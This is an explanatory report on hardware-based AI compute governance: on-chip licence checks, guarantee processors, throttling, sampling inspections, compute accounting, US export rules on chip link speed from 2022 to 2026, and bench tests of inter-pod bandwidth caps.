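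### Thousands of licence checks on one chip

If one piece of firmware controls whether a chip may run, an attacker only has to disable that firmware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead spreads this control over as many as 10,000 small circuits called security blocks. Each block checks licences independently and controls a piece of logic that the chip needs to work. The regulator's public key is wired permanently into the block.

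The blocks take up little room. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, and Ansari estimates that a whole block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use fewer than 400 million transistors, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Designers could place the blocks where a small signal delay would not slow the chip down. They could also put essential transistors beside the security circuits, so that an attacker who cut into those circuits would risk destroying the transistors.

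To assemble a cluster, an attacker would have to defeat many blocks on each of thousands of chips. Ansari sees a weakness in this arrangement, because the blocks are exposed across the chip's surface and no single barrier protects them all. The blocks also require a new chip design, so they cannot be added to accelerators that companies have already bought. Like firmware licences, they control how long a chip can work but not how many other chips it works with.

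### A processor that supervises the accelerator

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would give this job to a separate processor. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) required that even a highly sophisticated attacker be unable to bypass the check without permanently disabling the device, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) developed the proposal in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* with two researchers from the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The agency also commissioned the later study by Petrie and Aarne.

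The system consists of a "guarantee processor" and a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor monitors the accelerator's data, checks it against the current rules and can block work that breaks them. The enclosure protects both the guarantee processor and the accelerator from tampering. In the strongest version, the guarantee processor sits on the path that data takes into and out of the accelerator, perhaps inside a modified network card, so it does not have to rely on the accelerator to report its own activity.

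A guarantee processor is a general-purpose computer, so it could check many kinds of rule. Several guarantee processors could also communicate over encrypted connections to apply a rule across all their accelerators. They could add up the operations in one training run without counting any twice, and block the run when it reached a limit. A hundred-chip run on the same hardware could continue unaffected. Of the designs in this section, FlexHEG comes closest to enforcing a limit on the run itself.

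The protection the enclosure must provide depends on what the owner has promised. If a government only wants to verify past use, Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient, because the owner would not want inspectors to find broken seals on many devices. For a promise about future use, the enclosure must permanently disable the accelerator before anyone can extract its keys or remove the guarantee processor, because a government that openly abandons an agreement does not care whether it leaves traces.

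This makes false alarms expensive. If one enclosure in a thousand wrongly destroyed its chip each year, a cluster of 10,000 chips would lose ten a year. Petrie and Aarne list rare false alarms among 25 design goals, along with compatibility with existing cooling systems and little effect on link speed. They roughly estimate that developers might accept 1–2% higher costs ordinarily, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong support from national leaders or company executives.

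Engineers could add some versions of the guarantee processor to existing machines. NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks have slots for PCIe storage drives, and a guarantee processor could use an empty slot to read an accelerator's memory. But the readings would pass through several other components, where a sophisticated owner might falsify them. Ansari also points out that relying on one guarantee processor creates a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much performance an accelerator would lose if all its traffic had to pass through a guarantee processor.

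### Slowing a chip by degrees

Most licensing designs switch a chip between full performance and almost none. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026), by Ma, Forzani and two colleagues at Princeton, proposes a more gradual response. It describes four controls for a GPU's memory system. Three act on the L2 cache, which stores recently used data so that the chip doesn't have to fetch it again from slower main memory. One reduces the cache's size, another lengthens its response time, and the third limits how often it can send data. The fourth control restricts access to the smaller memories inside the processor cores.

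The group simulated an NVIDIA A100, an older data-center GPU, running the main calculations for the two stages of language-model inference, prompt processing and text generation. With one eighth of the cache available, prompt processing slowed by 80% and text generation by 3%. When the cache took eight times as long to respond, text generation slowed by 80% and prompt processing by 3%.

Ma and Forzani did not simulate training, but training, like prompt reading, processes many tokens at once, so a smaller cache would probably slow it much more than text generation. A regulator might therefore discourage training on a chip while leaving it useful for inference, although customers with long prompts would notice slower prompt reading. Six non-AI programs generally slowed much less than the language-model calculations. The main exception was a physics simulation, which relied on the memory inside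 the cores.

Each control needs at most about 10,000 flip-flops (circuits that store one bit) and can change level in a single clock cycle. Performance settled at its new level within 80,000 cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond.

An 80% reduction makes a run take five times as long, whereas RAND's fallback to 1% makes it take 100 times as long. Owners could make up for a fivefold slowdown by using five times as many chips. The throttle would also slow a ten-chip training run by the same factor as a ten-thousand-chip run, unless something else indicated the size of the run. Ma and Forzani intended the controls for AI systems that might be misbehaving, and they assume that nobody can alter the chip's circuits, even with physical access to it, which export-control designers cannot assume.

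| Design | What it can report | What it can enforce | New hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing counters, with signatures | Operations, traffic, power use | Nothing by itself | None |
| Licences in firmware | Firmware version, licences used | The chip halts when its licence runs out | None, if the chip has secure boot, rollback protection and protected memory |
| 10,000 licence-checking blocks | No record of links or run size | Blocks disable essential logic | About 0.5% of the chip's area |
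| FlexHEG | Operations and connections across many chips | Limits on whole runs, which authorised parties can change | A guarantee processor and an enclosure |
| Graduated throttling | Nothing | Slowdowns of up to about 80% | About 10,000 flip-flops or fewer per control |

### How long the designs would take

Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could develop a proof of concept for firmware licensing in three months and a sturdier version in six. In the best case, the licensing could reach both new and existing chips within a year. Owners would have to install the update on chips already sold. Petrie suggests that governments could compel them to do so, or make the update a condition of buying more chips, but smugglers would have little reason to comply with either requirement.

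Hardware takes longer. Ansari cites CNAS's estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, and that wide deployment would take about another four years. If the companies had started in 2024, when CNAS published the estimate, the mechanisms would be widely deployed sometime between 2029 and 2032.

Petrie and Aarne reached a similar total, 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work, using a different method. They allowed one to four years to add FlexHEG to all leading accelerator designs. They then added 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation of chips to stop being useful in frontier development, based on data on how quickly new chips outnumber old ones. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, before the industry finished its current wave of data centers, so they looked closely at equipment that engineers could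 add to existing machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version of this equipment in less than two years.

The 2.7 to 3.9 years apply to frontier training, which needs the newest chips because older ones cost too much to run at that scale. Developers of small models can use old chips for much longer. Hardware rules would therefore affect large training runs several years before small ones, even if the law treated both the same.

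### Finding a large run by checking a sample of chips

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed checking a random sample of chips instead of every chip. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights held in its memory. Developers would keep a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the weights from different stages. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the stored fingerprints, and ask the developer for the training record that explained each one. They could then repeat short parts of the training to check that the record was genuine, and use the record to work out the size of the whole run.

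If a run uses a fraction *f* of all chips, a randomly chosen chip misses it with probability 1 − *f*. The probability that a sample of *n* chips contains at least one from the run is therefore

probability of detection = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

The table shows how many chips out of a million a verifier must check to have a 95% chance of finding one. For scale, it also gives the largest run each group could complete in 90 days if the chips were H100s at 40% utilisation.

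| Chips in the run | Largest run in 90 days (FLOP) | Chips to check |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 29 |
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | about 300 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 × 10^24 | about 3,000 |
| 100 | 3.1 × 10^23 | about 30,000 |

Sampling therefore favours small users even without an explicit exemption. Three hundred inspections would very probably find the 10,000-chip run but would have only a 3% chance of finding the 100-chip run.

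Using fewer chips for longer would not help a developer avoid detection if inspections are regular. Ten thousand H100s could perform 10^25 FLOP in about a month, during which one round of 300 checks would have a 95% chance of finding them. One thousand H100s would need ten months, and ten monthly rounds, totalling 3,000 checks, would give the same 95% chance. The chance of detection depends on the number of chips multiplied by the number of months, and therefore on the total computation.

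Faster chips help a developer avoid detection because a training run needs fewer of them. A run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days needs about 3,200 H100s, which a verifier could detect with about 930 checks if there were a million chips in total. About 92 Rubin GPUs could do the same work at their 4-bit training speed, and finding one of them among a million chips would take more than 32,000 checks. A verifier who wanted to catch runs above a fixed number of FLOP would have to inspect more chips with each generation.

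These calculations assume that every chip is on the register. If a smuggler brings in 10,000 unregistered chips and trains only on those, *f* is zero and no number of inspections will find the run. The calculations also assume that each chip's log is accurate. If altered firmware saves fingerprints from a harmless model during a forbidden run, inspectors can pick the right chip and still find no evidence of the run. Attestation lets the verifier check that the chip used approved logging firmware. The verifier must also choose the sample, or the owner could leave out the chips used for the forbidden run.

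### Subtracting declared use from capacity

Compute accounting approaches the problem from the other side. A data center declares what its chips did, and a verifier checks the declarations and subtracts the confirmed use from the data center's total capacity:

unexplained chip-hours = total chip-hours − confirmed chip-hours.

If the remaining computation is too small for a forbidden run, the verifier does not need to know what it was used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests confirming declarations by repeating some of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating the total computation from outside with instruments such as power meters, which would also work for chips without secure firmware. This approach still has unsolved technical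 problems.

A verifier's measurement errors grow with the size of the data center. Suppose that 100,000 chips run for 90 days, or nine million chip-days, and that the verifier can account for them to within 2%. The uncertainty is 180,000 chip-days, enough to hide 2,000 chips working for the whole period. If those chips were H100s, they could perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A 100-chip run of the same length would use 9,000 chip-days, one twentieth of the uncertainty. In a data center with 1,000 chips, the same 2% error could hide at most 20 chips.

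An error of 2% may also be optimistic. Suppose a developer declares a training run at 40% of the chips' full speed but can run it at 45%. The declared work then needs only eight ninths of the declared time. On 100,000 chips, the developer gains the equivalent of about 11,000 chips for undeclared work, even though every declared calculation took place. Baker and colleagues list estimating a workload's best achievable speed as an open research problem. Power meters might help if the chips used noticeably more power at 45% than at 40%.

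Baker and colleagues deliberately limit their system to uses of thousands of chips for several months. That suits a rule about frontier models, but if many small runs can contribute to one large model, the system could miss it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. A verifier who ignored sites of that size would miss the run, so verifying a treaty might require monitoring even fairly small data centers.

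### Using attestation to prove that a cap is in force

A bandwidth cap could reduce the monitoring needed. If a pod cannot exchange gradients with other pods, a verifier knows the pod is not contributing to a larger run and has less reason to examine its work. Shavit's paper already connected limits on links with exemption from monitoring.

Exempting capped pods could reduce the number of inspections considerably. Suppose that 900,000 of the million chips sit in capped pods of 72. The verifier could check the caps on those 12,500 pods remotely and choose chips to inspect from only the other 100,000. A 10,000-chip run would then occupy a tenth of the chips open to inspection, so 29 inspections would give a 95% chance of finding it, instead of 300. The inspections would still miss any run small enough to fit inside a capped pod, so the limit on pod size would have to match the largest run the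 regulator was willing to ignore.

A distant regulator needs proof that a cap is in force, and attestation of connections could supply it. Each chip's report would include the hash of the firmware that enforces the cap, the current limit, the identities of the chips it is connected to, and the amount of data it has sent over each link. Every link would then appear in two reports. If chip A listed a connection to chip B but B did not list A, the verifier would know that at least one report was wrong. An unfamiliar identity would reveal an extra chip in the pod.

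The signed reports must cover every connection that can carry data out of the cluster. Otherwise, reports from 72 accelerators could accurately list only connections among those accelerators, while a network card in the same server received gradients over PCIe and sent them to the next building. To account for this traffic, either the card would need its own key and traffic counter, or the accelerators would have to count everything they sent over PCIe.

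Signed traffic counts could replace an enforced cap in some cases. A pod limited to 1 GB/s can send at most 86,400 GB a day. A regulator could leave the link at full speed and refuse to renew the chips' licences if the daily total exceeded that amount. Customers could then load a large model in seconds, which a strict cap would prevent. However, the chips would keep running until their licences expired, so a developer could train at full speed for nearly a week with six-day licences, or for several weeks with monthly ones.

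A bandwidth cap and signed attestation are not independent safeguards if both rely on the same root of trust. A successful attack on that root could let a chip's owner remove the cap and keep signing reports that it was in place. The physical switch that Scher and Thiergart prefer avoids this problem because a stolen key could not change the switch's position.

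## US export limits on link speed, 2022 to 2026

For about a year from October 2022, a chip's link speed partly determined whether companies could sell it to China without a licence. NVIDIA responded by making chips with slower links, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model on them. This episode is the closest thing to a real-world trial of a bandwidth limit, but the limit was mild and mainly slowed links within pods rather than between them.

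### The two-part test of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created category 3A090 for advanced AI chips. A chip had to meet two thresholds to fall into this category.

The first threshold was a total data rate of 600 GB/s, counting both directions, over all the chip's inputs and outputs except those to volatile memory (the chip's working memory). It also covered chips that were "programmable" to reach 600 GB/s, so a manufacturer could not comply by adding a limit that the buyer could remove by reprogramming the chip.

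The second was a processing score of 4,800. An exporter calculated a chip's score by multiplying its speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS) by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performed 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second scored 4,800, as did one that performed 300 trillion 16-bit operations. BIS used the highest speeds that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, so nobody had to measure the chip's speed.

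Both thresholds were at or just below the specifications of the A100, NVIDIA's leading data-center chip until the H100. The A100 has 600 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth and performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992.

This test applied to individual chips, but the same regulation also covered large systems. Exporters needed a licence if they knew that a chip would go into a "supercomputer" in China, which BIS defined as a system capable of 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second.) NVIDIA lists the H100 at 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so about 3,000 of them in that space would reach the 32-bit threshold.

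The supercomputer provision depended on what the seller knew. One company told BIS that a Chinese operator could buy a system below the threshold and quietly expand it later with equipment from other suppliers. BIS replied that it expected exporters to evaluate the information they received in the normal course of business, and that it would keep adding known supercomputer operators to the Entity List.

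### NVIDIA's A800 and H800

A manufacturer could avoid the licence requirement by keeping a chip below either threshold. NVIDIA kept the processing speed and slowed the links. Its A800 was an A100 with 400 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth instead of 600, and the H800 was a similarly modified H100. The H800's processing score was about 15,800, more than three times the threshold, but its slower links let NVIDIA sell it to China without a licence.

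Published figures for the H800's link speed seem to conflict. Early press reports put it at about half the H100's, which would be 450 GB/s, while DeepSeek's V3 technical report (2024) gave 160 GB/s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek engineers, explains the difference. NVIDIA reduced NVLink from 900 to 400 GB/s, or 200 GB/s in each direction, of which programs can use about 160.

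The remaining 400 GB/s left room for the chip's other connections. PCIe adds 128 GB/s on a chip of this generation, for a total of 528 GB/s, which is below the limit.

The H800 also had much slower 64-bit arithmetic than the H100, which Zhao and colleagues likewise attribute to regulatory compliance. AI training hardly uses 64-bit arithmetic, but scientific simulations do, and the supercomputer definition counted it.

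### How DeepSeek trained on slower links

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, with eight in each server. The model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them to process each token. The main training run covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days. Extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and later fine-tuning took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total of 2.788 million GPU-hours cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

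The slower NVLink mattered most for tensor parallelism. Each 470 MB exchange in the earlier Llama example takes about 1 millisecond on an H100's links and 2.4 on an H800's, or 2.9 at the speed DeepSeek achieved in practice.

DeepSeek therefore trained without tensor parallelism. This usually makes it harder to fit a model in memory, so its engineers saved memory in other ways, such as recomputing some intermediate results instead of storing them and keeping a running average of the parameters in CPU memory. They divided the model's layers among 16 pipeline stages and spread the experts in each layer over 64 GPUs in eight servers.

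This arrangement moved much of the traffic onto the network between servers. Each server had eight InfiniBand network cards, one per GPU, and each card carried 50 GB/s in each direction. NVIDIA's standard H100 server has eight network ports of the same speed, so DeepSeek's network was no faster than an ordinary H100 cluster's, although Zhao and colleagues describe the cards as compensation for the slower NVLink.

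Sending tokens to their experts took about as long as the calculations. If the GPUs had alternated between the two, they would have spent about half their time waiting. DeepSeek developed a scheduling method called DualPipe, in which the GPUs exchange one portion of the data while they calculate on another, so communication adds almost no time.

The engineers also reduced the amount of data sent over the network. Each expert layer has 256 experts that a token can be sent to, 32 on each of the eight servers, and the model chooses eight of them for each token. Those eight could all be on different servers, so DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers, which halved the worst-case network traffic. The sending GPU transmits the token once to each of those servers, and NVLink passes it to the right GPUs inside. This saves network bandwidth by using NVLink, which was still about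 four times as fast.

Sending tokens to their experts as 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers halved that part of the traffic. The results came back at 16 bits to keep the calculation accurate.

Some of these measures used up computing power. Zhao and colleagues report that up to 20 of each GPU's processor cores handled communication instead of the model's arithmetic during training. That is about 15% of the H800's 132 cores. The H800's slow NVLink was only part of the cause, because an H100 cluster running the same model would also need to forward tokens between its network and NVLink.

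The run was efficient despite the slower links. Zhao and colleagues put training at about 250 billion operations per token, which gives a total of 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 39% of the chips' full 16-bit speed over 54 days. Developers expect about 40% from chips with unrestricted links. This comparison somewhat overstates the H800's efficiency, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's full speed is twice as high. Measuring exactly how much time the slower links added would require a matching run on H100s.

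V3's low price also had more to do with the model's design than with links. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 2,450 billion operations per token, almost ten times as many as V3, because it uses all its parameters for every token, while V3 uses only some of them. DeepSeek's design would have saved most of that computation on any chip.

### What the H800 shows about tighter caps

DeepSeek's run is good evidence that a skilled team can work around a mild reduction in link speed. NVIDIA cut NVLink's speed by a factor of 2.25, and DeepSeek responded by dividing the model differently, improving its scheduling and sending smaller messages. It published most of these methods, so other developers can use them.

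The number of chips seems to have restricted DeepSeek more than link speed did. Its network design could connect 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues write that the company deployed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". One of these may have been the supercomputer definition, which has a limit of 200 petaflops. At 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second each, 2,048 chips reach 137 petaflops, but the full network would have far exceeded the limit.

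The H800 provides little evidence about the example cap in BIS's 2023 request for comments, which would have limited a set of up to 256 accelerators to 1 GB/s. DeepSeek's cluster would have made eight such sets, each with 256 network cards and a combined speed of 12,800 GB/s in each direction, or 12,800 times the cap.

The two limits also apply in different places. BIS's example slows only traffic leaving the set. In response to the 2022 rule, NVIDIA slowed the links inside each server, but the network between servers still ran at full speed. DeepSeek could move traffic from the slower links to that network, but a cap around the whole set would leave no fast route out.

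By a rough calculation, such a cap, set at 1 GB/s, would have made this run 88 times slower, so it would have taken about 13 years instead of 54 days. This assumes that DeepSeek kept its 16 pipeline stages and put two in each set of 256 chips. The experts for a layer and the copies that must share gradients would then fit inside one set, and only the results passed between stages would need to cross the capped links. These results are about 7,000 two-byte numbers per token. At the run's actual speed of about 3.2 million tokens per second, a set in the middle of the pipeline would have to send about 44 GB/s forward and another 44 GB/s back, which is 88 times the cap.

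DeepSeek's engineers would surely have redesigned the training again. Sending the results as 8-bit numbers, for example, would halve the delay. But their most important technique, overlapping communication with calculation, can save at most the time taken by the shorter of the two. It works well when the two take about the same time, as with V3, but saves almost no time when communication takes 88 times as long as calculation. Only methods that drastically reduce the amount of data sent could make the run practical.

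Limits on each chip's links also affect inference. DeepSeek used at least 32 GPUs in four servers to process customers' prompts, so a tight cap on bandwidth in and out of each eight-GPU server would have disrupted its service. Zhao and colleagues calculate that V3 could generate at most 67 tokens per second for each user with its experts spread across a 50 GB/s network. In a rack of 72 GPUs with NVLink at 900 GB/s in each direction, the limit would be about 1,200. These are theoretical maximums, but they show that a rule like the one from 2022, applied to larger pods, would slow down customers as well as developers.

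### Why BIS dropped the bandwidth test

On 17 October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced that link speed would no longer help determine which chips were restricted. It cited public comments, recent technological developments, and BIS's analysis of the first rule's effect on national security. The text of the new rule explained more specifically that BIS had learned that some chips outside the 2022 controls could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

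This happened more than a year before DeepSeek released V3. The company's results therefore support BIS's decision but cannot have caused it.

A company had asked how to calculate the data rate, and BIS replied in the rule that it was keeping this measure in the revised 3A090, but the new text of 3A090 has no such measure. A limit of 150 GB/s remains only in 3A991, a lower category with much lighter licensing requirements.

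BIS replaced the old processing score with total processing performance (TPP), which gives the same result for most chips but has a clearer definition:

TPP = 2 × multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions × bits per operation.

The formula includes a factor of two because a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Manufacturers must use the chip's theoretical maximum speed and the bit length that gives the highest score. They must exclude the higher speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros.

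The second new measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. Only circuits made with modern, non-planar transistors count towards the area. BIS added this measure to stop buyers from replacing a restricted chip with several smaller ones that together are just as powerful. The table gives the thresholds for chips that manufacturers design or market for data centers.

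| TPP | Performance density | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence required, normally refused for China |
| 1,600 to 4,799 | 5.92 or more | Licence required, normally refused for China |
| 2,400 to 4,799 | 1.6 to 5.91 | Exporter notifies BIS, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 to 2,399 | 3.2 to 5.91 | Exporter notifies BIS, which has 25 days to object |
| All other chips | | Outside 3A090 |

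A chip with a TPP of 2,399 avoids the controls only if it has at least 750 square millimetres of logic. That is almost the size of an H100 (814 square millimetres), for about 15% of the performance. The rule therefore makes the workaround expensive but does not eliminate it, because chips with a TPP below 1,600 are exempt at any performance density. Ten chips just under that limit would match an H100's TPP, and after October 2023 they could have links of any speed.

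Removing the bandwidth test was enough to restrict the A800 and H800, because both chips already exceeded the TPP threshold of 4,800. According to Export Compliance Daily, however, officials said the density threshold would capture them.

### A networking test in the 2023 executive order

Less than two weeks later, on 30 October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used link speed in a reporting requirement rather than an export limit. Besides training runs above a set threshold, companies had to report any computing cluster whose machines were in one data center, were connected by networking of more than 100 Gbit/s, and could together perform at least 10^20 operations per second for AI training. Reaching that speed with 16-bit numbers would take about 100,000 H100s.

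The networking condition distinguished machines that could work together from unrelated computers in the same building. It did not restrict anyone's links, and the size condition already exempted small developers. For comparison, DeepSeek's 2,048 chips have about 2% of the computing speed that the size condition required, measured at 16 bits.

The 100 Gbit/s threshold was high for identifying clusters capable of large training runs. It equals 12.5 GB/s, while gradient synchronisation in the Llama 3.1 405B example averages about 4 GB/s per chip. If every chip had its own connection at just under 100 Gbit/s, a developer could probably still train a frontier model without meeting the order's definition. BIS's example of 1 GB/s for a whole set, published the same month, was much closer to a speed that would prevent such training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone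 could learn whether companies would choose slower networks to avoid reporting.

### The H20, with slow processing and fast links

After BIS removed the bandwidth test, NVIDIA designed a new chip for China, the H20. It has a TPP of 2,368 and about the same area as the H100, which gives it a performance density of 2.9, just under both limits. Since the rules no longer limited link speed, NVIDIA gave it the H100's full 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth.

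| Chip | Processing score | NVLink, both directions | Licence for China, 2022 rule | Licence for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | No | No |

NVIDIA designed its export chips closely around the thresholds both times. In 2022 it reduced link speed and kept processing speed, and in 2023 it did the opposite. A Chinese developer would need almost 14,000 H20s to match the processing speed of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s. But the H20 has about 15 times as much NVLink bandwidth relative to its processing speed as the H800, so tensor parallelism would be practical again.

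The H20 is also well suited to inference, because generating text depends mostly on how fast a chip can read the model from memory, and the H20's memory bandwidth of 4 TB/s is higher than the H100's. The 2023 thresholds thus affected training more than inference, as a bandwidth cap between pods would. Unlike such a cap, they slowed small training runs as much as large ones.

In April 2025, the US government restricted the H20 as well, without publishing a new threshold. According to an NVIDIA securities filing, officials told the company on 9 April that it needed a licence to export to China the H20 and any other chip that matched its "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". They cited the risk that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. NVIDIA expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments.

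BIS had prepared for such a step in 2022 with a rule on supercomputers. The rule allowed it to impose a licence requirement by notifying a company directly if it saw an unacceptable risk of use in a supercomputer. This is quick, but the limit is not published in a regulation that designers at other companies can read. The government changed course within months and began granting licences for the H20 in August 2025.

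### Measuring link speed without limiting it

In December 2025, President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China (law firm ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100 and its full 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, with faster memory. Its links are more than twice as fast as those of the H800, which the United States had restricted two years earlier.

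The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. BIS had normally refused licences for such chips, but it now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify.

This rule includes link speed again but sets no maximum, so a chip can qualify whatever its link speed. The exporter must state the chip's "interconnect bandwidth" in the application, along with its TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power use. An independent laboratory must then confirm that the chip's interconnect bandwidth, TPP and memory are no higher than declared.

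BIS defines interconnect bandwidth as the total data rate over all the chip's inputs and outputs, in both directions, excluding connections to other chips in the same package. The 2022 rule left out memory, but every connection to main memory must now count towards either memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, wherever that memory is. A designer therefore cannot hide a fast link by describing it as a connection to memory in another machine.

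The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the tests there, and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It must check every shipment but may test a representative sample that it selects itself. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. In 2022, BIS relied on manufacturers' brochures rather than laboratory tests.

The same kind of laboratory could check compliance with a future bandwidth cap by measuring how fast chips communicate before export. It could not tell whether the buyer later removes the limit, or whether the buyer connects 100 chips or 10,000.

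The 2026 rule tries to control scale by capping total supply. For each product, the combined TPP of the chips exported to China and Macau may not exceed half the combined TPP of those the manufacturer has shipped to US customers. A company that has sold 200,000 H200s in the United States can sell up to 100,000 in China and Macau. This limits the total computing power gained from these sales, but the cap is the same whether one buyer gets all 100,000 chips or 1,000 buyers get 100 each.

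Exporters must also describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for screening people who use the chips remotely, and list intended remote users from China, Russia and several other countries. A buyer that rents out computing power needs BIS's agreement to transfer the parameters of models trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the application. BIS may check these statements by any method it considers appropriate, but the rule does not require the chips to report how their owners connect or use them.

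## Bench tests of bandwidth caps

The H800's links ran at a little under half the H100's speed, but a cap like the one BIS described in 2023 would cut traffic between groups of chips by a factor of thousands. Evidence about caps that tight has to come from laboratory tests. In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin published measurements from a small cluster, along with the code to repeat them. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal for a cap of 1 Mb/s, supervised the project.

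### Four GPUs and one cable

The cluster consisted of two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two NVIDIA A100s. A single Ethernet link, rated at 100 Gb/s (12.5 GB/s) each way, connected the servers. Each server represented a pod, so the quantity of interest was the amount of data crossing that link. Inside a server, the two GPUs communicated over PCIe at about 32 GB/s because this A100 setup had no NVLink.

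A small monitoring program on each server read the network counters and reported them every 15 seconds. Data exchanges during training come in bursts lasting milliseconds, so Sarbakysh and Moskvin averaged the readings over five minutes.

Two workloads represented forbidden training. One fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B (trained the finished model further) for 400 steps, and the other did the same with a small mixture-of-experts model, Mixtral 3.7B. Both divided the model's parameters among all four GPUs, so each server had to fetch parameters from the other as well as exchange gradients. This takes about one and a half times as much traffic as ordinary data parallelism.

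Three workloads represented permitted inference. Llama 2 70B answered questions in up to 1,024 tokens, Stable Diffusion XL generated images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and Wan2.2 generated five-second videos. To simulate a developer trying to get around the limit, Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained Llama 3.1 8B with DiLoCo, a low-communication method in which the two servers each trained alone for 500 steps before exchanging updates.

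| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2–3 GB/s on average |
| Low-communication training | Almost none, with bursts of 0.15–0.20 GB/s |
| Text generation | About 10 kB/s on average |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 kB/s |
| Video generation | Below 1 MB/s, with long gaps between bursts |

Ordinary training used at least 200,000 times as much bandwidth as text generation. Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed a limit of 1 MB/s. All the inference workloads stayed within it once their models had loaded.

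Image generation came closest to the limit, even though the model received only one request every two seconds. If the peaks reflect that rate, each image took about 1.4 MB. A pod generating ten images a second would then need 14 MB/s, so a regulator could not apply the same cap to every pod. Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend basing limits on the number of requests and the size of the answers. The cap of 1 Mb/s (125 kB/s) proposed in 2024 would have been too low even for their small test.

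### An alarm and a hard cap

The low-communication run cut the total data sent between the servers from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The monitoring still detected it, because each exchange produced a burst at least 150 times the proposed limit.

An alarm reports excess traffic but doesn't stop it, while a hard cap holds data back and makes the sender wait. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used two alarm rules, one for sustained bursts above 1 MB/s and one for more than 2 GB in an hour. They concluded that a hard cap of 1 MB/s would prevent the forbidden runs from finishing in a reasonable time, but their traffic figures come from an uncapped link.

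Ordinary training sends 10 TB across the link, which takes under an hour and a half at 2 GB/s and 116 days at a capped rate of 1 MB/s. That exceeds the hundredfold slowdown Scher and his co-author wanted. The low-communication run sends only 100 GB, which would take about 28 hours under the cap. This is roughly 20 times as long as ordinary training takes without a cap, well short of their target.

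The alarms have a similar gap. If the developer spread each exchange out evenly at just under 2 GB an hour, the flow would be about 0.56 MB/s, which would set off neither alarm, and the whole run would take about 50 hours. A verifier who expected only text would notice traffic 55 times higher than usual, but one who had allowed for images might not.

This loophole is much more useful for small models than for large ones. At 2 GB an hour, a single uncompressed exchange for a model with 671 billion parameters would take 28 days.

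Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that a developer could also escape the first alarm, though not the hourly total, by timing short transfers to fall between the 15-second readings. More frequent readings would help, but they found that a monitor accurate to a fraction of a millisecond would be hard to build. A hard cap avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the timing of readings.

### Loading a model under a cap

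A server must load the model before it can answer queries. Llama 2 70B takes up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, so loading it at 1 MB/s would take 39 hours. In the experiment, loading exceeded the limit once at the start of each inference run, and traffic then fell far below the limit.

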